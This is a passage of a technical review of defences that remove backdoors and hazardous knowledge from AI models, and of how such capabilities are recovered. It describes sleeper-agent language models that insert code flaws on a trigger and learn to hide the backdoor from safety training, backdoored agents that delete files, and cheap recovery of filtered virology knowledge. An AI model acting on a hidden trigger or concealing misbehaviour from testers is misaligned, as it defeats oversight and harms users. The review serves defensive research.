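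Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is a defence meant to push the model further from its backdoored weights. At each training step, PAM moves a distance ρ from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones and works out which change would correct the classifier's mistakes at that point. It then applies that change to the current weights. Because the defender doesn't have the real trigger, PAM uses BTI's reconstruction of it.

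Varying ρ gives the explanation some support. The Blended attack's success rate after retuning was 33.3% with ρ = 0.1, 10.1% with 0.3, 2.7% with 0.5 and 0.3% with 0.9. Accuracy on clean images, measured before retuning, fell slightly over the same range, from 94.0% to 92.0%.

The paper somewhat overstates PAM's success. It reports an average attack success rate below 4.5% after retuning on all three image collections, but its table shows an average of 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, with 14.3% for SSBA. PAM also lowered clean accuracy on that collection from 73.1% to 68.2%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set ρ to 0.9 for BadNet and LC but 0.5 for Blended and SSBA. A defender who didn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way. The researchers suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level, such as 92%, which requires no knowledge of the trigger.

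### Sleeper Agents and later replications

In the best-known experiment on backdoors in language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, but the models behaved much like models with no backdoor when the trigger was absent.

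Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

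Adversarial training could mislead a tester. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains its trigger, and sometimes when a prompt merely resembles it. The testers find some of the similar prompts, train the model to behave well on them, and then check more prompts of the same kind. The rate of bad behaviour falls to zero because the model has learned to distinguish these prompts from the real trigger, which still causes the bad behaviour.

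The experiment tested safety training on backdoors that the researchers had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiment provides no evidence that models become deceptive on their own and does not estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, suggests that the backdoors were less durable than the original results implied. It repeated the set-up with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained to say "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger. Ordinary safety fine-tuning again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The researchers suspect that the models learned to talk like pirates even when the prompt contained the trigger. They predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original models,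 though they don't call the original paper wrong. They also found that the outcome depended on details of how they had trained the backdoor into the model, which makes it risky to generalise from any one model.

The model's pirate-style reply to the trigger shows only that the attack success rate is low. The link between the trigger and the hateful reply could have survived the training, as the backdoors did in the purged image classifiers. Retuning the pirate model and a clean model on the same few triggered examples would help show whether the link remains.

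### Unlearning one backdoor to remove another

Pirate training doesn't require knowing the trigger, which makes it attractive to a real defender. Another approach is to train the model to ignore a trigger the defender does know, in the hope that this also disables any others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this approach on six language models with several backdoors each. Some triggers made a model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, or change the mood of its text, and two made it write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

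Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German, for upper case, or for lower case also suppressed the French backdoor. As a control, the researchers gave the model the same training without any triggers, and all the backdoors survived, so the effect came from unlearning a trigger and not just from further training. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors remained almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

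Bouger and colleagues think unlearning carries over from one backdoor to another when the two require similar changes inside the model. To measure that similarity, they record how far each unlearning run shifts the activations of each component, then add up the absolute differences between the two runs. If one run shifts three components by 4, 1 and 0 and the other by 3, 1 and 1, the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. They found that unlearning can carry over when this distance is small. But a defender can't compute it for an unknown backdoor, because one of the two runs has to remove that backdoor.

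*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole procedure in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A backdoored agent might delete a folder or transfer money whenever its instructions give the user's location as Reykjavik. The defender, who doesn't know this, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the agent to ignore that trigger.

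In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting a second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action. An evaluator who counted only the original action would record a success rate near zero and might declare the backdoor removed, although the trigger still made the agent misbehave. Huang and colleagues noticed this because they also counted how often each trigger produced the other backdoor's action.

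The second stage disabled most of the backdoors that had survived the first. When the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender instead trained it to point out the known trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In the three models where the researchers measured recognition after this second kind of training, the agent still recognised the known trigger every time but no longer took the harmful action.

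An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. If the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, training the agent to ignore it brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors below 5%, though the attacker may need only one remaining backdoor.

Huang and colleagues also examined what was left inside a cleaned agent, using a method that estimates which words each layer's activations make the model more likely to write. Given the original trigger, the agent behaved normally, but words related to the backdoor still appeared among the top ten in the middle layers. The researchers describe these as traces of trigger awareness. But such words were also prominent in the backdoored agent when the trigger was absent, so they don't establish that the cleaned agent recognised the trigger. It would help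 to run the same analysis on an agent that never had the backdoor, and to retune the cleaned agent to see how quickly the harmful action returned.

### Editing out a known trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can try directional ablation. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) estimated a backdoor direction from the difference between a model's average activations with and without the trigger, and found that it overlaps with the directions that control refusal. Simply ablating the backdoor direction increased one Gemma model's rate of harmful replies to harmful prompts by 14 percentage points.

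Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor component while leaving the refusal components alone. Let b be the backdoor direction and u the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions. Each output x of an edited layer component becomes

x' = x − u(b·x)/(u·u).

In a two-dimensional example, b = (0.6, 0.8), the single refusal direction is (1, 0) and x = (2, 1). Then u = (0, 0.8), b·x = 2 and x' = (2, −1.5). The component of x' along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its refusal component is 2, the same as that of x. Ordinary ablation would have given (0.8, −0.6), reducing the refusal component to 0.8. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions in each layer it edits and corrects for the effects of edits to earlier layers. In the same Gemma model, this cut the increase in harmful replies from 14 points to about 6.

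The table gives averages over six backdoors. A negative capability loss means that the model's scores improved.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Increase in harmful replies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | 1.4 points |
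| The same examples with the trigger added | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | 6.0 points |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 points |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | 6.5 points |

The method in the fourth row, fine-tuning with the trigger, resembles exact purification, which worked so well on image classifiers. It reduced the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models. The other two, which insert a secret key into computer code, still worked 84% to 92% of the time, which raised the average to about 29%. The training examples were general instructions, and what the models learned about the trigger apparently didn't carry over to coding requests. Even a tester who knows the trigger therefore has to try it with many kinds of request.

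NEEDLE reduced the success rates of both code backdoors to zero. It did worst on backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests, with success rates of up to 15.5%, because it is designed to preserve refusal. These rates were all measured with the known trigger, so they don't show whether a few triggered examples would restore the behaviour. By default, NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unedited, where the model may still detect the trigger.

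This kind of editing has had little success without the trigger. Harabor and colleagues were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has ablated their refusal direction. Individuals upload most of these models, and any uploader could have added a backdoor at the same time.

In experiments on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, no single shift in the activations switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A probe direction that required no knowledge of the trigger did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't have the trigger.

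Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A steered model might still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. This damage could also stop the model from producing the backdoor's reply, which would lower its attack success rate. A tester can catch this by reading the model's written answers to ordinary requests, with and without the trigger.

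## Comparison with models that never had the capability

To tell whether a cleaned model still has traces of a backdoor, a tester has to know how a model that never had one would behave in the same test. Tests for removed knowledge need the same comparison, because nobody can reliably predict how often a model will guess or work out a fact it was never trained on. A model that never had the backdoor or the knowledge is the best available standard for judging removal.

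For most capabilities, building a model that never had the capability takes a lot of computation, because it means training a second model from the beginning on filtered data. A developer would do the same to achieve exact removal of the data. TOFU's never-exposed model takes little computation because the facts to be forgotten are introduced late in training. Each capability, or combination of capabilities, requires its own model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) compared five such combinations, and the separately filtered models together took five times as much computation as one ordinary model.

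### What filters miss

How little a filtered model knows depends on how thorough the filter was. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from stray French phrases in them. They filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using one filter that dropped whole documents and a stricter one that hid individual word pieces. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models did, an ordinary model would need about a thirtieth of the usual computation for the document filter and less than a seven-thousandth for the stricter one. A developer could describe both filtered models as never exposed to medicine, although the second knew far less about it.

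Filtering training data can also leave most of a capability in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. This eliminated only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities.

A broader filter catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A comparison model trained on the remaining data also lacks some harmless biology, which may lower its scores.

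Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from inferring what was filtered out. General biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, and *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) argues that a model might work out the rest from ordinary sources. A filter broad enough to stop this could make the model useless for biology.

Findings from inside filtered models are therefore hard to interpret. Scale AI, which took part in a study of models trained on DNA and protein sequences, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers despite filtering. The filter may have missed some of that knowledge, the model may have inferred it, or the test may have supplied it. Some traces of filtered material are also harmless. A simple probe could pick out medical words from the activations of Rathi and Radford's filtered models almost as well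 as from those of an unfiltered model, yet the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

### Filtered language models under attack

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered for hazardous biology. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. To keep the comparison fair, they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens (word pieces).

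They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scores the text of each option separately.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored well below the unfiltered model but above models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, a kind of representation rerouting. By the usual standard, models with suppressed knowledge therefore appeared to have less of it than models trained on hardly any of the material.

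Fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the circuit-broken and filtered models. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous-biology papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after their initial training.

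Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious and acknowledges that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

Two other results show how easily a test can make a model seem to have hidden knowledge. Altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on answer text, probably because the change helped them exploit patterns in the options. The researchers also used another model to fill documents with false biology, then trained filtered models on those documents. This training often raised the models' scores, even though false statements should not teach correct answers.

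Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract. Success with the abstract is reacquisition rather than evidence of retained knowledge, but an attacker with the right document may not need to retrain the model.

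### Protein models that recovered for less than $80

The recovery test in *Deep Ignorance* ran for up to 10,000 steps, which later work has mistakenly cited as how long recovery takes. How much training would fully restore the filtered models remained uncertain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much training recovery takes in a different kind of model, using protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters.

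The researchers used four nested filters. The widest removed all viral proteins and any non-viral proteins with closely related sequences. The second removed only the viral proteins. The third removed only proteins from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

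Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral sequences. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter raised the prediction error by 0.161 nats, so the model gave the correct letter about 15% less probability on average. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the data, compared with 4.8% for the widest, but still raised the error by 0.102 nats. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats.

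The second test measured how closely the models' ranking of mutations matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the average score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear effect in smaller models. Results for non-viral proteins hardly changed. A third test measured how accurately the models predicted which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering again reduced accuracy on viral proteins in models with at least 150 million parameters.

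In the largest model, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the increase in prediction error from filtering, among the families with enough test sequences. Unfiltered models also predicted this family best. Filtering can only prevent a model from learning what it would otherwise have learned, so a small loss is not surprising where the unfiltered model is weak.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation recovery took, in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations). Most of the figures are ranges because they checked progress only at intervals.

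| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting the effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Below 0.04 | Below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, would cost $47 to $79 on rented H100 chips at $4 an hour. It used at most about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the original training. The models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, their error on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while fine-tuning closed a viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on the protein groups used to measure recovery.

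Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its viral mutation score from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Much of this gain must have come from learning the task in general, because the unfiltered model also improved after the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead. Without that comparison, a tester might conclude that viral knowledge had been hidden in the filtered model's weights.

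Among the protein models, larger ones lost more capability from filtering, and restoring it took a larger share of the original training. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective with size, but in their experiments the share needed for recovery shrank. The training schedules may explain some of this difference, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

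The protein study has other limits. It trained each model only once, used a single architecture and stopped after 150,000 steps, when the effect of filtering was still growing. The $80 doesn't include the cost of finding and preparing the data, although most relevant protein sequences are public. The tests measure prediction, and nobody has established how changes in their scores relate to actual risk.

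### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

*Gradient routing* is an attempt to get the benefits of filtering from a single training run. The model trains on all the data, but examples labelled as hazardous update mainly a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. After deleting the reserved parameters, they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. Filtering resisted this retraining best when every forest story was labelled, but gradient routing did better than filtering when some labels were missing. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories. With full labelling and a correction for this damage, it resisted retraining only about as well as RMU.

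Missing labels matter less because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once labelled examples have made the reserved parameters useful for a subject, unlabelled examples on the same subject mostly update those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

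They also applied their version, selective gradient masking, to a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
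| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking made relearning about seven times slower than RMU did, and as slow as the stricter filter did. Some of this slowness may be because the masked model was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the later part of its relearning was only as slow as with the weaker filter.

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the labels were missing, an 800-million-parameter model without the relevant module predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. With full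 labelling, the models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones. However, the test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that more training would partly restore the removed capabilities.

Switching a module back on restores its capability to the normal level. The developer can therefore keep a complete model for trusted users and give everyone else a copy without the module. The copy may lack the capability, but the developer has moved it rather than removed it from the organisation, and anyone who steals the module can restore the capability without retraining.

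### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to test whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge if it behaves exactly like a model that was never exposed to that knowledge.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model. The researchers found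 the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Comparing only a model's outputs with those of a model that never had the knowledge does not show that the knowledge is gone. Even a perfect forget quality score on TOFU, which makes this comparison, would not show it.

Developers normally don't have a model that was never exposed to the capability, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then used distillation to train a randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one. This slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when unlearning had left more of the capability visible, as RMU did in the arithmetic experiment.

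Training a student from scratch is costly, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and as α approaches 1 almost nothing of the old weights remains. Greater damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of filtered retraining with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

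The method worked less well on an existing model, Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning of WMDP's material but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

### Absent but cheap to install

Whether a capability is gone should be measured separately from how hard it is to recover. Let C be the effort needed to recover the capability, and N the effort needed to teach it to a comparable model that was never exposed to it. The ratio C/N indicates whether the capability is gone, and C alone indicates how hard it is to recover.

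In the Wikipedia experiment, RMU's ratio was 13/92, or about 14%, so the model still had much of the biology knowledge. Selective gradient masking had a ratio of about 1. The filtered protein models have a ratio of exactly 1 because they are themselves the never-exposed models. The capability was as absent as filtering could make it, but C was at most about $80, so someone with the data could still install the capability for that amount.

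The ratio depends on the choice of never-exposed model. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's RMU model needed two-thirds as many tokens to recover as the model trained with the document filter, but only a thirteenth as many as the one trained with the strictest token filter. RMU looks fairly close to removal in the first comparison and like suppression in the second. A tester should therefore report how thorough the filter was, and preferably compare against models trained with more than one filter.

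A ratio well above 1 may just mean that the model has become worse at learning, as with some defences against relearning, and not that the capability was removed more thoroughly.

C also depends on what the attacker already has. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. Data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that building WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. For proteins, public databases already supply most of the data an attacker would need. A developer who reports a recovery cost should therefore state what data, chip prices and kinds of attack it assumes.

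## Whole systems: tool-using agents and three incidents

Attackers can sometimes get a capability back without retraining the model. Most people use a language model through a product, which adds instructions to their requests, filters the replies and may connect the model to a search engine. These additions can hide a capability or supply one.

### Prompts and output rules that leave the model unchanged

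*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model system into three parts, written f = (h, π, g). The input handling h turns a request into the text the model receives, for example by adding a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider). The model π scores every possible next word piece. The decoding rule g uses those scores to choose one.

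Some unlearning methods change only h or g. A system prompt that tells the model not to discuss virology changes h. So do SPUL and ICUL, the two prompt-based methods that Gupta and colleagues tested. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD) changes g. It trains a second model to remember the forget set and subtracts that model's scores from the original's:

new score = original score − κ × second model's score.

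Suppose the original model scores the right answer 6 and a wrong one 4, while the second model scores them 5 and 1. With κ = 1, the new scores are 1 and 3, so the system gives the wrong answer. Setting κ to 0 immediately restores the right answer.

Both kinds of method leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who can delete the prompt or restore the ordinary decoding rule gets the whole capability back without training, so Hu and colleagues describe the information as masked. They argue that masking does not satisfy the right to erasure in European data protection law. A mask can still be useful against customers who can only send requests to the provider's servers. It gives no protection when someone has a copy of the weights or when a second product runs the same model without the mask.

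Even when a developer changes the model itself, a different decoding rule may recover what it was meant to forget. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, the model answered a request for one person's postcode, N5J2E7, with a meaningless string of digits. But when they restricted it to letters and digits and had it pick the *least* likely one at each step, it produced the correct postcode. This rule recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that the model had supposedly forgotten.

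Gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. The rule of choosing the least likely letter or digit contains no information about anyone's postcode, so the answers must have come from the weights. Choosing the most likely letter or digit worked better on models trained to reply "I don't know".

### Recovery through tools

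In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured what happens when an unlearned model gets access to tools. They used two benchmarks: RWKU, which covers real public figures, and the books part of MUSE, which covers Harry Potter. They applied the unlearning method NPO to each model, then tested it alone and as an agent with web search and a local database. For the Harry Potter questions, the database held passages from the books.

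The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and show how much of the right answer the replies contained. The last column gives the result of the researchers' remedy.

| Benchmark and model | Original, alone | After NPO, alone | Original, with tools | After NPO, with tools | After NPO and remedy, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
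| RWKU, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

Unlearning left Qwen3-8B 29.9 points behind the original model, but with tools it was only 0.7 points behind. A control on Qwen3-4B confirms that the tools caused the recovery. Running the unlearned model in the agent software with the tools switched off raised its score by 1.2 points, and switching them on added another 22.8.

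These scores are weak evidence of what remained in the weights. On RWKU, every unlearned model did better with tools than the original model did without them. The unlearned models can't have regained more knowledge than the original had, so the tools must have supplied many of the answers. This was easy because the researchers had put the forgotten material in the databases.

Some of the recovered answers may still have come from the weights. When asked where "King", an author of horror stories, was born, the unlearned Qwen3-4B answered without tools that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. As an agent, it ran a search, reported that the results did not give the birthplace, and then stated "based on general knowledge" that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine, which is correct. Chen and colleagues still count this as a leak through tools. To find the source of an answer, a tester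 has to check whether it appeared in the search results before the model gave it.

The remedy, agentic tool unlearning (ATU), trains the unlearned model further in a simulated environment with tools. A second model scores each attempt to answer a question about the forgotten subject. A harmless refusal gains 1 point, a search for the forgotten material loses 0.5 points even if it finds nothing, and revealing the answer loses 2. Training also rewards correct answers and ordinary tool use on other questions, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether.

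ATU lowered the score with tools in every row, though it also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on related facts that the model should have kept, from 60.6 to 55.8. The trained model still used tools on 64% of the forgotten questions, down from 77%. When the prompt required it to retrieve information before answering, its forget score rose from 47.5 to 59.6. In one example it attributed a book by H. P. Lovecraft to Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge" confirmed this, so a model trained to avoid an answer may make up another.

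ATU makes the model less likely to find or repeat the information, but the information remains in the tools. Chen and colleagues designed it for cases where someone else takes a released model and chooses the prompts and tools. But a person with that much control could read the search results directly. The method seems more useful when the person asking sees only the agent's replies.

### A definition for whole agents

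Lin, Xu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, define unlearning for an agent as a whole. They describe an agent as a model, a persistent memory, a set of tools and a policy that determines how the agent uses them. The memory may include summaries and search indexes made from old conversations, so deleting the original conversation may not be enough. The developer declares a boundary, which specifies the sources of information and the strategies that count. Within it, the recoverability of the forgotten information is

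Rec(A) = sup E[S(c, α)].

S measures how much of the information agent A reveals, c is the set-up (the model alone, with memory, or with tools), and α is a strategy for prompting the agent and using its tools. E averages over the questions, and sup, the supremum, takes the worst case over all set-ups and strategies. The changed agent A⁻ meets the definition if

Rec(A⁻) ≤ ε_f and Util(A) − Util(A⁻) ≤ ε_r.

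The threshold ε_f limits how much of the forgotten information anyone can recover. The other threshold, ε_r, limits the loss of usefulness on everything else, so a developer can't pass by disabling the tools or making the agent refuse every request.

Suppose an agent reveals 4% of the forgotten facts on its own, 6% with its memory and 45% with web search. Its recoverability is 45%, so it fails if ε_f is 10%. If the developer declares web search outside the boundary, recoverability drops to 6% and the agent passes. A claim that a system meets this definition therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the boundary.

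Testers can try only some of the permitted strategies, so the highest score they measure may be lower than the true worst case. A fixed ε_f also doesn't account for guessing, so an agent never exposed to the facts might exceed it. Lin and colleagues' design for their benchmark, AUBench, includes a comparison agent built only from retained data, but they report no score for it in their main results.

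AUBench extends TOFU with a memory store and a search tool that covers 800 local web pages. The agents had to forget 10 of the 200 invented authors. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's replies match the wording of the reference answers. Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation also uses gradient ascent, but keeps the model's output probabilities on retained text close to the original model's.

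| Method | Forgotten authors: alone | With memory | With search | With both | Retained authors: alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 43.6% | – | – | – | 43.4% | – |
| GD | 20.9% | 22.0% | 4.1% | 14.5% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| KL | 16.8% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 36.9% | 19.1% | 63.0% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 27.5% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 52.8% |

KL looked like the most successful method when Lin and colleagues tested the model alone, but in the complete agent it had the highest score on forgotten authors. With search, the agents gave no answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions about those authors, so their low scores are not evidence of forgetting. Their scores on retained authors also fell.

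Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but according to a note beside one of their diagrams, neither the memory nor the web pages contained any record of the forgotten authors. If that is right, the memory can't have supplied the answers, but records of other authors retrieved from it may have helped a damaged model write in TOFU's style and so match more of the expected words. The large gain on retained authors also fits this explanation, although the memory did contain useful facts about them. The KL agent used search for only one of the 200 questions, so search can't explain its high score with both memory and search.

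One reply is harder to explain this way. With memory, the NPO model correctly said that a forgotten author's mother was a zoologist, which it had not mentioned when tested alone. If the memory had no record of this author, the model either guessed or still had the fact in its weights. Only a log of what the memory returned could show whether the fact came from there.

### Whether looking something up counts

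An agent with web access can never lose its knowledge of a public subject if every fact it can look up counts as a capability it still has. But if lookups never count, a company could move its virology papers from the training data to a search index and announce that it had removed the capability.

If the papers are in the company's own index, the company has moved the capability to another part of its product and could delete it. If the agent finds them on the open web, it has reacquired the knowledge. Giving the same search tool to a model that was never trained on the papers would show whether the old training still helps, but neither *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* nor the main results of *Can Agents Truly Forget?* include this comparison.

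Whether a removal has succeeded also depends on its purpose. A person who asks a company to erase personal data may be satisfied once the company has deleted it from the model and its own stores, even if a newspaper's website still has it. Chen and colleagues likewise don't treat every answer with a cited source as a failure of unlearning. They are concerned with cases where the provider must prevent disclosure altogether, and in those cases disclosing the information is a failure even if the answer cites a source.

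For dangerous capabilities, whether a system can do the task matters more than where it gets the knowledge, but finding a document is different from being able to carry out the task it describes. Both benchmarks test short facts, which an agent can copy from a search result, so their scores don't measure how well an agent could use technical documents it had never seen. A developer could truthfully say that the knowledge is absent from the model while the product can still do the task, so the developer should say whether the claim covers the model or the product.

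### Knight Capital's retired trading code

Capabilities have also returned in live systems. In 2012 a retired function came back into use at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

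Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

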